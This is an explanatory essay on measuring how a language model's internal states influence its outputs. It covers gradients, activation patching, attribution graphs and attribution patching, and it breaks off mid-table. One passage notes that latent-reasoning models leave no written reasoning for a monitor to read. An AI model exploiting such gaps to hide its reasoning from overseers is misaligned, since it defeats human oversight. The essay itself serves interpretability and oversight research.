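# Measuring how a model's internal states influence its outputs with derivatives, and what this offers oversight

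## Latent states, derivatives and what an overseer can see

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a score for every possible next piece of text. In between, it computes many vectors, layer by layer, which researchers call latent states or activations. Training determines what these vectors contain, rather than an engineer, and someone using a chat interface never sees them. They matter for oversight (checking what a model does and why, and correcting it) because everything a model does with a prompt passes through them.

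One way to study a latent state is to differentiate the output with respect to it. This is possible because the network is composed of additions, multiplications and other operations that are smooth or nearly so. The derivative measures how fast a chosen output would change if the state changed very slightly, and researchers often interpret it as the state's causal influence on the output. It takes little compute to calculate, but it is harder to tell whether it is a good guide to what the model is doing. Much of the difficulty comes from how text is converted into numbers and back.

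### One prompt, from text to next token

Before a model processes the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", a program cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments or single characters. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool that lets non-experts inspect a model, reports that "Colosseum" alone is four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

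Each layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has two parts. Attention lets a position draw on its own vector and those of earlier tokens, never later ones. A feed-forward network then works on each position by itself. Neither part overwrites what is there. Each adds its result to the running vector at that position, the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts this in one line, where $h_\ell$ is the vector at one position after layer $\ell$ and each $\Delta$ is what one part adds:

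$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), represents each token position with a vector of 4,096 numbers at each of its 32 layers. A ten-token prompt therefore produces about 1.3 million numbers in the residual stream.

After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding, to get one raw score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Only the scores at the last position are used to predict the next token, since only that position has access to the whole prompt. A program then picks a token according to the probabilities, here most likely "Rome", appends it to the text and runs the model again.

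### The derivative and the backward pass

The derivative $dy/dx$ is the change in $y$ divided by the change in $x$, when the change in $x$ is very small. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) works through the function $y = \ln x_1 + x_1 x_2 - \sin x_2$ at the point $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 5$, where $y$ is 11.652. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $1/x_1 + x_2 = 5.5$, so moving $x_1$ from 2 to 2.01 raises $y$ by about 0.055.

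With many inputs there is one such rate for each, and the list of them is the gradient. For a latent state $h$ with $d$ coordinates and a single output number $y$, say the logit for "Rome", it is

$$\nabla_h y = \left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_d}\right)$$

In Gaperon that makes 4,096 rates for each state. When several outputs are of interest at once, their gradients stack into a matrix, the Jacobian, with one row per output:

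$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial h_j}$$

Nobody has to work these out by hand, because of the chain rule: rates multiply along a path. If a state affects the output only by way of the next layer's state, then

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_\ell} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_{\ell+1}}\,\frac{\partial h_{\ell+1}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

A layer-10 state at "Colosseum" can affect the final score only if attention in later layers carries its influence to the last position. Attention can do this in one step, at any of the later layers, or in several steps through positions in between, such as "city". The derivative adds up the contributions of all these paths.

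Software applies the chain rule in two phases. It first runs the model forward and stores the intermediate values. Then it starts at the output, where the derivative of $y$ with respect to itself is 1, and works back towards the input, multiplying and adding derivatives. This backward pass gives the gradient of $y$ with respect to every latent state at every layer and position.

Computing a gradient takes surprisingly little work. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning*, it typically takes two to three times as many operations as the function itself, and never more than six times as many, however many inputs there are. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls this the "cheap gradient principle" and credits the observation to Phil Wolfe. In one benchmark from *Automatic differentiation in machine learning*, with 43 input variables, the backward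 method took about twice as long as evaluating the function, while estimating the same gradient by nudging the variables numerically took about 26 times as long. The main drawback of the backward method is memory use, since the software must keep the intermediate values or recompute them.

One backward pass gives the derivatives of a single output number. A full Jacobian generally needs one pass per row, which means about 50,000 passes to cover every next-token logit in GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that researchers commonly differentiate a vocabulary logit or a probability. The result describes a state's influence on that output only. The same state may have a large effect on the logit for "Rome" and almost none on whether the model writes a full stop afterwards.

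### Derivatives for training and derivatives for influence

Most backward passes have nothing to do with inspecting a model. They serve to train it. In training, the number at the end is the loss $L$, a measure of how badly the output misses the desired one, and the engineer wants its derivative with respect to the parameters $\theta$, the weights that define the model. Each training step moves the weights a little way against that gradient. To measure influence, a researcher leaves the weights alone, chooses an output and differentiates it with respect to a latent state $h$:

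$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} \ \text{(training)} \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial h} \ \text{(influence)}$$

Derivatives with respect to weights and derivatives with respect to states are easy to mix up because the same procedure produces both. Suppose a layer multiplies an incoming vector $u$ by its weights $W$ to get $v = Wu$. The gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the weights is $(\partial L/\partial v)\,u^\top$, so training software has to compute the derivative with respect to the state $v$ first, as a by-product of finding the weight gradient.

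The parameter derivative describes how a slightly different model would do on the same example, while the state derivative describes how the current model's output on a given prompt depends on one of its intermediate vectors. Machine-learning researchers who praise a design as differentiable usually mean that gradient descent can train it. This doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand the trained model. Today's large language models can all be trained this way, and their internal workings remain mostly obscure.

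### Changing a state and watching the output

A derivative describes the effect of changes too small to notice. To measure the effect of a larger change, researchers alter a latent state and let the rest of the model run. The usual method is activation patching, which Lincroft and colleagues explain with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its latent states, then runs the Colosseum prompt as a baseline. In a third run, the researcher uses the Colosseum prompt again but replaces the state at one layer and position with the saved one, and the model computes everything downstream from the replacement. If the answer shifts to "Paris", the saved state was enough to cause the shift. In the tool's demonstration, moving the layer-20 state at "Tower" into a Colosseum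 prompt changed the answer to "Paris".

Activation patching can only reveal what differs between the two prompts, so it misses any component that treats both alike, even an essential one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with different comparisons. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, using an Italian version of the sentence locates those that track the language, and changing "city of" to "country of" locates those that select which fact to recall.

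What a patch tests also depends on its direction. Putting a state from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the reverse tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component that works only if two others, A and B, are both right. Corrupting A alone in an intact run breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone in a corrupted run has no effect because B is still wrong. If the component needs only one of A and B, restoring either is enough, and corrupting just one has no effect. A null result from a single patch is therefore weak evidence that a state doesn't influence the behaviour.

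Ablation needs no second prompt. The researcher replaces the state with zeros, or with its average over a dataset, and checks which behaviors fail. Heimersheim and Nanda find the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation, but they prefer patching to either, because ablation tends to push the model further from the conditions it normally runs in. Ablation also understates the importance of a component that has a backup. Some attention heads become active only when others fail, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 measurement by McGrath and colleagues in which the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect.

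Researchers still judge derivatives against patching experiments, because a patch shows what the model does after a real change, while a gradient only predicts it. Gradients take less computation, however. Testing every layer and position of a ten-token prompt in a 32-layer model takes 320 patched runs, but one backward pass gives the gradient at all 320 places. Attribution patching uses those gradients to estimate the effects of patching.

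### Reasoning in text and reasoning in vectors

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. They produce this chain of thought by repeating the loop described above hundreds or thousands of times, each time reducing a vector of thousands of numbers to a single token.

The chain rule gives no useful derivative through the step where the program picks a token. If the program always takes the highest-scoring token, slightly raising the logit for "Rome" usually leaves the output unchanged, but at a tipping point the output switches from another token to "Rome". The emitted token is therefore a step function of the state, with a derivative that is zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Random sampling doesn't fix this, because the drawn token still changes in jumps even though the probabilities change smoothly.

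Sampling tokens only partly breaks the chain of derivatives, because later positions attend to the latent states at earlier positions as well as to the tokens there. A researcher can therefore hold the text fixed and differentiate the answer's logit with respect to a state from the middle of the reasoning. That derivative omits the state's influence through the text, where a different state leads to a different token and then to a different argument. In a written chain of thought, this may well be the larger part of the state's influence.

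A latent reasoning model takes the token out of the loop. The standard example is Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, from Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. In its latent mode the model takes the last layer's vector at the current position and feeds it straight back in as the next input embedding. After a set number of these latent thoughts it returns to ordinary text and gives its answer. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, give a formula that covers this whole family of models:

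$$h_t = F(\text{prompt}, e_1, \dots, e_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

Here $F$ is the transformer, $h_t$ is the latent thought and $e_{t+1}$ is the vector that goes back in. In Coconut $g$ changes nothing.

Hao and colleagues train the model in stages. It first learns from examples with full written reasoning. Then vectors replace the first written step, then the first two, and so on. The training loss covers only the remaining text, so a latent thought only has to help predict that text and doesn't have to encode the step it replaced.

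*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) arrives at a similar design in a different way. One model learns two tasks at once. As the teacher, it writes out its reasoning and then the answer. As the student, it produces six latent thoughts and then the answer, using a small two-layer network as $g$. An extra loss term pulls the student's latent states towards the teacher's at every layer, at the token just before the answer (the colon in "The answer is:").

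On GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic word problems, a GPT-2 trained with CODI scored 43.7%, against 44.1% for a GPT-2 that writes out its steps and 34.1% for Coconut. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, CODI trailed written reasoning by more, 55.6% against 61.6%. Coconut does better when a problem calls for search. Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* reports that it scored 97% on one such test, against 77.5% for the version that reasons in text. All of these models are small, as is the four-billion-parameter model to which Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) have since applied both methods in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*.

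Hao and colleagues describe their latent thoughts as "fully differentiable" with training in mind, but the same property lets a researcher compute state derivatives. Because no sampling happens between latent thoughts, the researcher can differentiate the first answer token's logit with respect to the first thought, through all the thoughts in between. The chain of derivatives breaks once the model starts sampling text. Reasoning in latent thoughts also leaves no written reasoning for a monitor to read.

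### What an overseer may want to know about a state

An overseer who wants to know what a latent state contains can use a reading technique such as the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to a state from an intermediate layer as if that layer were the last. In the PatchLens demonstration, the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer-20 state at "Tower". Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks high at an early layer, and that information the model uses may not rank near the top.

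A latent state can be legible and still have little effect on the output. Hao and colleagues interpreted Coconut's latent thoughts on a logic task as a search through several candidate paths. Aswal and colleagues trained their own Coconut model on that task, and when they removed all of its latent thoughts at test time, accuracy went from 98.0% to 97.8%. On arithmetic, the same removal cut accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%, so the thoughts did matter there.

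Li and colleagues give a precise meaning to what would have happened had a latent thought been different. They overwrite the thought, keep the prompt, the weights and the earlier thoughts fixed, and let the model recompute everything after it. The result depends on the replacement, so zeros, a dataset average and the corresponding thought from another problem can each have a different effect.

A derivative measures how a model's output would change if an internal state changed very slightly. It doesn't show what the state contains. An overseer usually wants to know the effect of a larger change, such as whether a model would still have rejected a loan application if the state that carries the applicant's address had carried a different address.

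## Defining causal influence as a derivative

Courts in discrimination cases face a question much like the one about the loan applicant's address. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) quotes a 1996 American ruling in which the test is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race and everything else had stayed the same. The argument for treating a derivative as a causal influence starts from the fact that anyone with a model's weights can run this experiment on the model, whereas nobody can run it on an employer.

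A derivative is a causal effect, though a very local one, if three premises hold. First, a network is a fully known, deterministic causal model of its own output. Second, adding a small vector to one of the network's internal states is an intervention on that model. Third, the derivative is the limit of the intervention's effect, divided by the vector's size, as the vector shrinks to zero.

### The network as a causal model

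Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, treats a causal model as a list of equations, one per variable, each giving the rule by which that variable gets its value from others. To find out what $Y$ would have been had $X$ been $x$, one strikes out the equation for $X$, writes $X = x$ in its place and solves the rest, leaving the background conditions $u$ as they were:

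$$Y_x(u) = Y_{M_x}(u)$$

Here $M$ is the original model and $M_x$ is the altered one. Economists find it hard to get the equations because they have to estimate the coefficients from data, and hidden common causes can bias the estimates. With a neural network, the code and weights are the equations. The prompt corresponds to $u$ (together with the random draws, if the model samples text), a latent state to $X$, and a logit to $Y$. Running the model solves the equations, and activation patching replaces one of them.

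Some of the effects Pearl defines are also easier to measure in a network than in medicine. Measuring them in a patient would require observing that same patient both with and without a treatment, which is rarely feasible. A researcher can run a model on the same prompt any number of times, altering one internal state, and the runs will otherwise be identical up to rounding error.

The premise applies only to the model. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* that it is crucial to distinguish the causal structure a network induces from the causal structure of what it models. For example, if a loan model's score has a large derivative with respect to the state that represents an applicant's address, that state strongly influences the score, but this is not evidence that applicants' addresses affect whether they repay.

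The textbook intervention overwrites a variable with a constant, whereas a nudge leaves the variable's equation in place and adds a term to it. Adding a term is actually the older idea. The economist Trygve Haavelmo, writing in 1943, modelled a government that holds national income at a target by adding an adjustable spending term to the equation for income. According to Pearl, it was Strotz and Wold who turned this into "wiping out" the equation, in 1960. The additive version suits a transformer well, because its residual stream is already a running sum, and a nudge of size $\varepsilon$ in direction $v$ is one more term:

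$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}} + \varepsilon v$$

On a single prompt the two versions come to the same thing. If the state would have been $h^*$, then adding $\varepsilon v$ to it and overwriting it with $h^* + \varepsilon v$ have identical consequences. Dividing the change in output by $\varepsilon$ and letting $\varepsilon$ shrink gives the derivative in that direction:

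$$\lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{y(h^* + \varepsilon v) - y(h^*)}{\varepsilon} = \nabla_h y \cdot v$$

This limit exists only if $y$ changes smoothly with the state. A logit changes smoothly, apart from isolated kinks in some networks, but the token the program picks does not.

### Path coefficients

Causal coefficients of this kind are older than neural networks. By 1921 the geneticist Sewall Wright had developed a method that draws causal relations as arrows in a diagram and gives each arrow a number, the path coefficient. Wright (1934) defined it as the fraction of the dependent variable's standard deviation for which a factor is directly responsible, meaning the fraction that would be found if the factor varied as much as it does in the data while all the others stayed constant.

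The modern definition drops the standard deviations. Take the equation $Y = \alpha X + \beta Z + U_Y$, in which $U_Y$ stands for everything the model omits. Pearl (2017), in *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals*, defines the coefficient on $X$ as

$$\alpha = \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\, E[\,Y \mid do(x), do(z)\,]$$

The notation $do(x)$ means that an experimenter sets $X$ to $x$ rather than observing that value. So $\alpha$ is the derivative of an expected outcome under intervention. Pearl also gives a form without an expectation for a single case $u$, $\alpha = \partial Y_{xz}(u)/\partial x$. This second form carries over to a network, where nothing is random once the prompt is fixed.

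The $do$ is essential because a derivative does not always measure a causal effect. In Haavelmo's example, two variables affect each other, with $y = ax + \varepsilon_1$ and $x = by + \varepsilon_2$. If we only record pairs of $x$ and $y$ and fit a line through them, its slope will not, in general, be $a$, the effect of $x$ on $y$. We can get $a$ by controlling $x$ and observing how $y$ changes.

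To find a total effect, one multiplies the coefficients along each chain of arrows from $X$ to $Y$ and adds the products. This is the chain rule that a backward pass applies to a network. A linear model has the same coefficients for every case, but a network's coefficients depend on the prompt and the current values of the states, so each backward pass gives the coefficients for one run.

### Direct and total derivatives

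Suppose a model consists of two equations:

$$h_2 = 2h_1, \qquad y = 3h_1 + h_2$$

If $h_1$ rises by one unit while the researcher holds $h_2$ fixed, $y$ rises by 3, so the direct derivative is 3. If $h_2$ can change too, it rises by 2 and adds another 2 to $y$, so the total derivative is 5. An ordinary backward pass returns 5 because it includes effects through everything downstream of $h_1$. To get 3, the researcher has to apply a stop-gradient to $h_2$, which makes the software treat it as a constant.

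Whether the direct or the total effect matters depends on the question. Pearl illustrates this with a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which can cause thrombosis too, so its indirect effect is to lower the risk. The direct effect describes the biology and stays the same across groups of women with different chances of becoming pregnant, while the total effect varies. In the toy model, changing the first equation to $h_2 = -3h_1$ leaves the direct derivative at 3 but reduces the total to 0. An overseer who saw only the total would conclude that $h_1$ isn't used, even though the output depends on it directly.

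In a nonlinear model, the direct effect can also depend on the value at which we hold the intermediate variable. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin if and only if treated, and whose treatment works only in the presence of aspirin. If we hold aspirin at the level the patient takes when untreated, which is none, the treatment has no direct effect. Pearl calls the effect measured this way the natural direct effect. If we hold aspirin at some other dose, the treatment does have a direct effect, which Pearl calls the controlled direct effect.

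A direct derivative in a network is a natural direct effect, since the software holds the intermediate states at the values they took in that run. Direct and indirect derivatives always add up to the total, as 3 and 2 do above, but the natural effects of larger changes may not. Pearl's patient recovers with treatment, yet the natural direct effect is zero, and so is the indirect one if aspirin does nothing by itself. The additivity of derivatives is attractive for dividing an output among its causes, and much of the work on tracing influence inside language models depends on it.

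### Output, direction and units

Even with the fixed parts settled, "the influence of this state" needs a more precise definition before it can be expressed as a number. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues ask interpretability researchers to state their estimand (the exact quantity that would answer their question) and the class of interventions that defines it. For a derivative, this means specifying which output is differentiated, in which direction the state moves and in what units.

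Suppose a model has only two possible next tokens, "Rome" and "Paris", and nudging an internal state raises both logits by 2 per unit. The derivative of the "Rome" logit is 2, but the derivatives of the difference between the logits and of the probability of "Rome" are both 0, because probabilities depend only on differences between logits. If the nudge raises only the "Rome" logit, the difference changes by 2 per unit, and the probability $p$ of "Rome" changes at a rate of $2p(1-p)$. This rate is 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.002 when $p$ is 0.999. Measured by probability, the state looks about 250 times less influential in the second case, only because the model is already nearly certain. The difference between the logits is the natural choice for studying why the model favours "Rome" over "Paris".

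The rate at which the output changes also depends on the direction in which the state moves. Suppose a state has two coordinates and the gradient is $(3, 4)$. The rate is 3 along the first coordinate, 5 along $(0.6, 0.8)$, and 0 along $(0.8, -0.6)$. The length of the gradient, here 5, is the rate in the direction that increases the output fastest, but the state may never move in that direction on real text.

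Two early methods for image classifiers, both from 2018, incorporated these choices. Been Kim and colleagues at Google used examples to choose the direction. They trained a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations on pictures of, say, stripes from its activations on random pictures, and called the direction that separates them a concept activation vector. The derivative of the "zebra" score along this vector measures how the score responds to slightly more of whatever the linear classifier picked up. Influence-directed explanations, by Leino and colleagues, let the user choose which output to differentiate with respect to neurons inside the network. This could be the score for one class, or the score for one class minus the score for another.

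The size of a derivative depends on the units of the state, and a network's internal states have no natural units. In the toy model, if we measure $h_1$ in units ten times larger, the total derivative goes from 5 to 50, even though the model hasn't changed. Similarly, if we multiply a state by ten and divide the next layer's weights by ten, every output stays the same but the gradient at that state shrinks tenfold. A larger gradient at layer 20 than at layer 5 therefore doesn't show that layer 20 matters more.

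Standardising the coefficient removes its units, as in Wright's path coefficients. If $X$ and $Y$ have standard deviations $\sigma_X$ and $\sigma_Y$, the standardised coefficient is $\alpha\,\sigma_X/\sigma_Y$, which now depends on the population. In *Statistical Methods in Biology*, Wright used a study of adopted children to estimate how strongly home environment affected their IQ scores, and wanted to apply the estimate to children living with their own parents. He pointed out that the raw coefficient transfers to the second group. The standardised coefficient changes because heredity and environment are correlated in that group. With a language model, dividing each state by its spread over a dataset puts the layers on a common scale, but the influence of a given state, in the same model on the same prompt, then depends on the dataset.

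### Derivatives with parts of the network frozen

Besides individual states, researchers sometimes hold parts of the network's computation fixed. Swish, a function that many language models use in their feed-forward layers, shows how this changes the derivative. It multiplies a number by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the same number: $\text{Swish}(x) = x \cdot \sigma(x)$. At $x = 2$, the gate is about 0.881 and the output is about 1.762. The ordinary derivative is about 1.091, which includes the effect of the gate opening further as $x$ grows. If the gate is held fixed, the derivative is the gate's value, 0.881.

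The ordinary derivative predicts changes in the output, while the frozen one accounts for the output's current value. If $x$ goes from 2 to 2.1, the output rises by 0.1093. The ordinary derivative predicts a rise of 0.1091, and the frozen one predicts 0.0881, which is about a fifth too low. But multiplying the frozen derivative by $x$ gives the output exactly (0.881 × 2 = 1.762), whereas multiplying the ordinary one by $x$ gives 2.182.

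Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, does this to whole language models. The software runs the model as usual, but in the backward pass it treats three things as constants: the gates in the feed-forward layers, the weights with which attention mixes positions, and the scaling factor by which normalisation layers divide each vector. The result, the detached Jacobian $J^+$, has one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding up the products rebuilds the model's final output vector $y^*$:

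$$y^* = \sum_i J_i^+(x^*)\, x_i^*$$

The rebuilt output has a relative error of about one part in a million at ordinary numerical precision, for models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The ordinary Jacobian doesn't rebuild the output in this way. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", a few directions account for nearly all of the matrices' effect, and several decode to tokens about bridges and the Golden Gate.

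The phrase "locally linear" in the title could mislead, because Golden says explicitly that the reconstruction holds only at the exact input, not in its neighbourhood. Exact reconstruction also doesn't establish that the detached Jacobian measures influence, because for any function with input vector $x$ and output $y$, the matrix $y x^\top / \lVert x \rVert^2$ turns $x$ into $y$. The detached Jacobian's advantage over such a matrix is that it follows the model's own paths.

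Attribution graphs apply the same idea to smaller parts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed them at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. They first train a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, built from millions of units called features. Only about a hundred features are active at each token, and many of them respond to something a person can recognise. For a given prompt the researchers add correction terms so that the substitute reproduces the model's output exactly, and they freeze the attention weights and the normalisation factors. The influence of a source feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is then

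$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the derivative of the target's input with respect to that activation, with the frozen parts as constants. Because nothing nonlinear remains between the two features, a target's input is exactly the sum of the influences arriving at it. In one example the model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each through features for the first letter of the word, to features that promote "DAG".

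Freezing hides how the frozen parts came to have their values. Attention multiplies a weight $a$ by a vector $v$ from an earlier position, and both depend on earlier states, so the derivative with respect to such a state $h$ has two terms:

$$\frac{d(av)}{dh} = a\,\frac{dv}{dh} + v\,\frac{da}{dh}$$

Freezing attention keeps only the first term. The graph for "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" shows that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". The graph for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended is even less informative. It traces the answer "B" to the option marked B but skips the step that identifies 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless". An ordinary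 backward pass would keep the second term, but the output would no longer divide neatly among its sources.

An attribution graph also describes the substitute rather than the model, so it has to be checked against the model itself. When Ameisen and colleagues removed features in the underlying model, the graph's estimates of how much one feature influenced another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. Perturbing the substitute and the real model in the same way produced similar responses one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses, but they do not replace interventions. The open-source library *circuit-tracer*, available on PyPI, supports both steps. One function computes the "direct effect" of each feature to build a graph, and another sets features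 to chosen values and shows how the output changes. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, groups at EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, among others, have since worked with Anthropic on replicating and extending the method.

### Rate, contribution, necessity and actual cause

The influence in an attribution graph is a derivative times an activation, so it is a contribution rather than a rate. The difference is clearest when the activation is zero. Ameisen and colleagues describe "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that other features suppress when the question concerns a familiar name. On such a prompt, the "can't answer" features contribute nothing, so by default they don't appear in the graph. The output may still be highly sensitive to them, and the model may answer only because they are inactive.

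Necessity is a different matter again, since it concerns whether the outcome would have changed without the state. Suppose a model approves a loan when a score $y$ is above zero, and removing a state means setting it to zero:

| Score | State | Derivative | Derivative × state | Decision with the state removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y = 5h + 100$ | $h = 2$ | 5 | 10 | still approves |
| $y = 5h - 5$ | $h = 2$ | 5 | 10 | rejects |
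| $y = 5h + 1$ | $h = 0$ | 5 | 0 | still approves |
| $y = \min(h, 1) - 0.5$ | $h = 3$ | 0 | 0 | rejects |

The first two rows have the same derivative and the same contribution, but only in the second is the state necessary for the approval. In the last row the state is necessary even though its derivative is zero, because the score stopped rising once $h$ passed 1. So no threshold on the size of the derivative would correctly separate the cases where the state is necessary from those where it isn't. The table also assumes that zero correctly represents the state's absence. Unlike a derivative, a contribution or a test of necessity always needs such a baseline.

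An actual cause of an outcome is an event that took place and brought the outcome about. An actual cause isn't always necessary, because an outcome can have two causes that would each have sufficed alone. Joshi and colleagues trace the formal treatment of actual causes to work by Halpern and Pearl in 2005. A derivative doesn't identify actual causes. It can be large for a state whose only connection to an approval is that a slight increase in that state would have raised the score a little.

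### Whether sensitivity counts as causal

One may accept all this and still object to the word "causal". On this view, a derivative measures how sensitive a formula is to one of its terms, which is a property of the formula. Calling it causal influence would wrongly suggest that it explains why the model did something.

Sensitivity under intervention is what "causal effect" means in the literature the term comes from. Pearl uses the word "sensitivity" to define a direct effect as how much the outcome responds when the cause changes and everything else in the analysis is held fixed. The derivative of a curve fitted to observed data need not be a causal effect in this sense. In 1992, the statistician Nanny Wermuth and the economist Arthur Goldberger disagreed over a related point, with Wermuth denying that the coefficients in economists' equations could mean what Goldberger claimed. Pearl concludes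 that both were right, because the coefficients have no meaning as summaries of observed data but a clear one as slopes under control, the rates at which the outcome changes when someone sets the cause. A network's derivative is a slope under control. Researchers can check this by adding a small vector to the state, running the model again and comparing the outputs, which they cannot do with a regression on survey data.

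Given the definition, the reply seems right to me, but it establishes less than the word "causal" suggests.

The derivative supports the claim that a tiny change to this state, on this prompt, would change this output at this rate. Joshi and colleagues set a similar limit on claims about larger interventions, using a model's refusals of harmful requests as their example. They hold that if altering a state changes how often the model refuses, a researcher may say that intervening on that state changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the state is the refusal mechanism.

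A derivative of zero also doesn't show that a state has no influence. For Pearl's patient, let $t$ be the amount of treatment, $a$ the amount of aspirin, and $y = t \cdot a$ the recovery. If the patient always takes aspirin and treatment in equal amounts, then $a = t$ and $y = t^2$. When the patient is untreated ($t = 0$), the direct, indirect and total derivatives are all zero, yet a full dose ($t = 1$) raises recovery from 0 to 1.

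## From a small change to a real one: attribution patching and its errors

Patching usually changes a state by a large amount. Attribution patching assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate, the gradient, throughout that change. For Pearl's untreated patient, this assumption wrongly predicts that a full dose does nothing. How well a gradient can replace a patching experiment depends on how often the assumption fails like this in language models, and on whether researchers can detect these failures without running the patch.

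### The estimate and its cost

Let $M(a)$ be the chosen output, say the logit for "Rome", as a function of one component's activation $a$, with the prompt and the rest of the model fixed. The component may be a whole residual-stream state. It may also be something smaller, such as a neuron (one unit of a feed-forward network) or an attention head (one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer). Let $\delta$ be the component's activation on a second prompt minus its activation on this one. Patching the component then has the effect

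$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a)$$

Taylor's theorem expands $M(a+\delta)$ in powers of $\delta$. If we keep only the first two terms, $M(a) + \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$, and subtract $M(a)$, we get the attribution-patching estimate:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$$

Attribution patching uses two forward passes to record the activations on the two prompts and one backward pass to compute all the gradients. The more components there are, the more computation this saves over activation patching. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, processes a prompt of 1,024 tokens, so patching them all would take 2.7 billion runs for a single pair of prompts. They credit Neel Nanda with proposing attribution patching in 2022, and note that researchers who prune networks had used much the same formula since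 2016.

Attribution patching can fail completely if the output is poorly chosen. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) gives the example of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their original values. It is zero before any patch and can't go lower, so its gradient there is zero for every component, which makes every estimate zero too.

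### Curvature and saturation

If $M(a) = a^2$ and a patch raises $a$ from 1 to 2, then $\delta = 1$ and the gradient at the starting point is 2. The estimate is therefore $2 \cdot 1 = 2$, but the true effect is $4 - 1 = 3$. The estimate is too low because the slope increases as $a$ goes from 1 to 2. The next term in the Taylor expansion, half the second derivative times $\delta^2$, accounts for this increase. Here it equals $\tfrac12 \cdot 2 \cdot 1 = 1$, which brings the estimate to exactly 3.

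Now suppose $M(a) = \min(1, a)$ at $a = 2$, and a patch sets $a$ to zero, so $\delta = -2$. The output falls from 1 to 0, so the true effect is $-1$. But the function is flat at $a = 2$, so the gradient is zero and so is the estimate. The second derivative is also zero, so adding the second-order term doesn't help. This is called saturation. The component has already raised the output to its maximum, and would still do so if $a$ were slightly smaller. The loan score, which stopped rising once its state passed 1, saturated in the same way.

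The gradient at the starting point has no information about the slope further along, so the remedy is to look there. Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along the straight line from $a$ to $a + \delta$ and multiplies the average by $\delta$:

$$\delta\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla M(a + t\delta)\,dt = M(a+\delta) - M(a)$$

The equality is the fundamental theorem of calculus, so with enough points on the line the answer is exact. In the example, four evenly spaced points at 1.75, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25 have gradients 0, 0, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.5, and $0.5 \times (-2) = -1$. This method needs a backward pass at each point for each component, and the points in between may be activations that no real prompt produces.

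Real networks saturate smoothly, without a sharp corner, but this does not rescue the second-order term. The sigmoid function $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ rises from 0 to 1 and levels off at both ends. At $a = 6$ it has almost reached 1, and setting $a$ to zero halves it:

| Function and patch | Gradient × change | With the second-order term | Gradient averaged along the path | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
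| $a^2$, from 1 to 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
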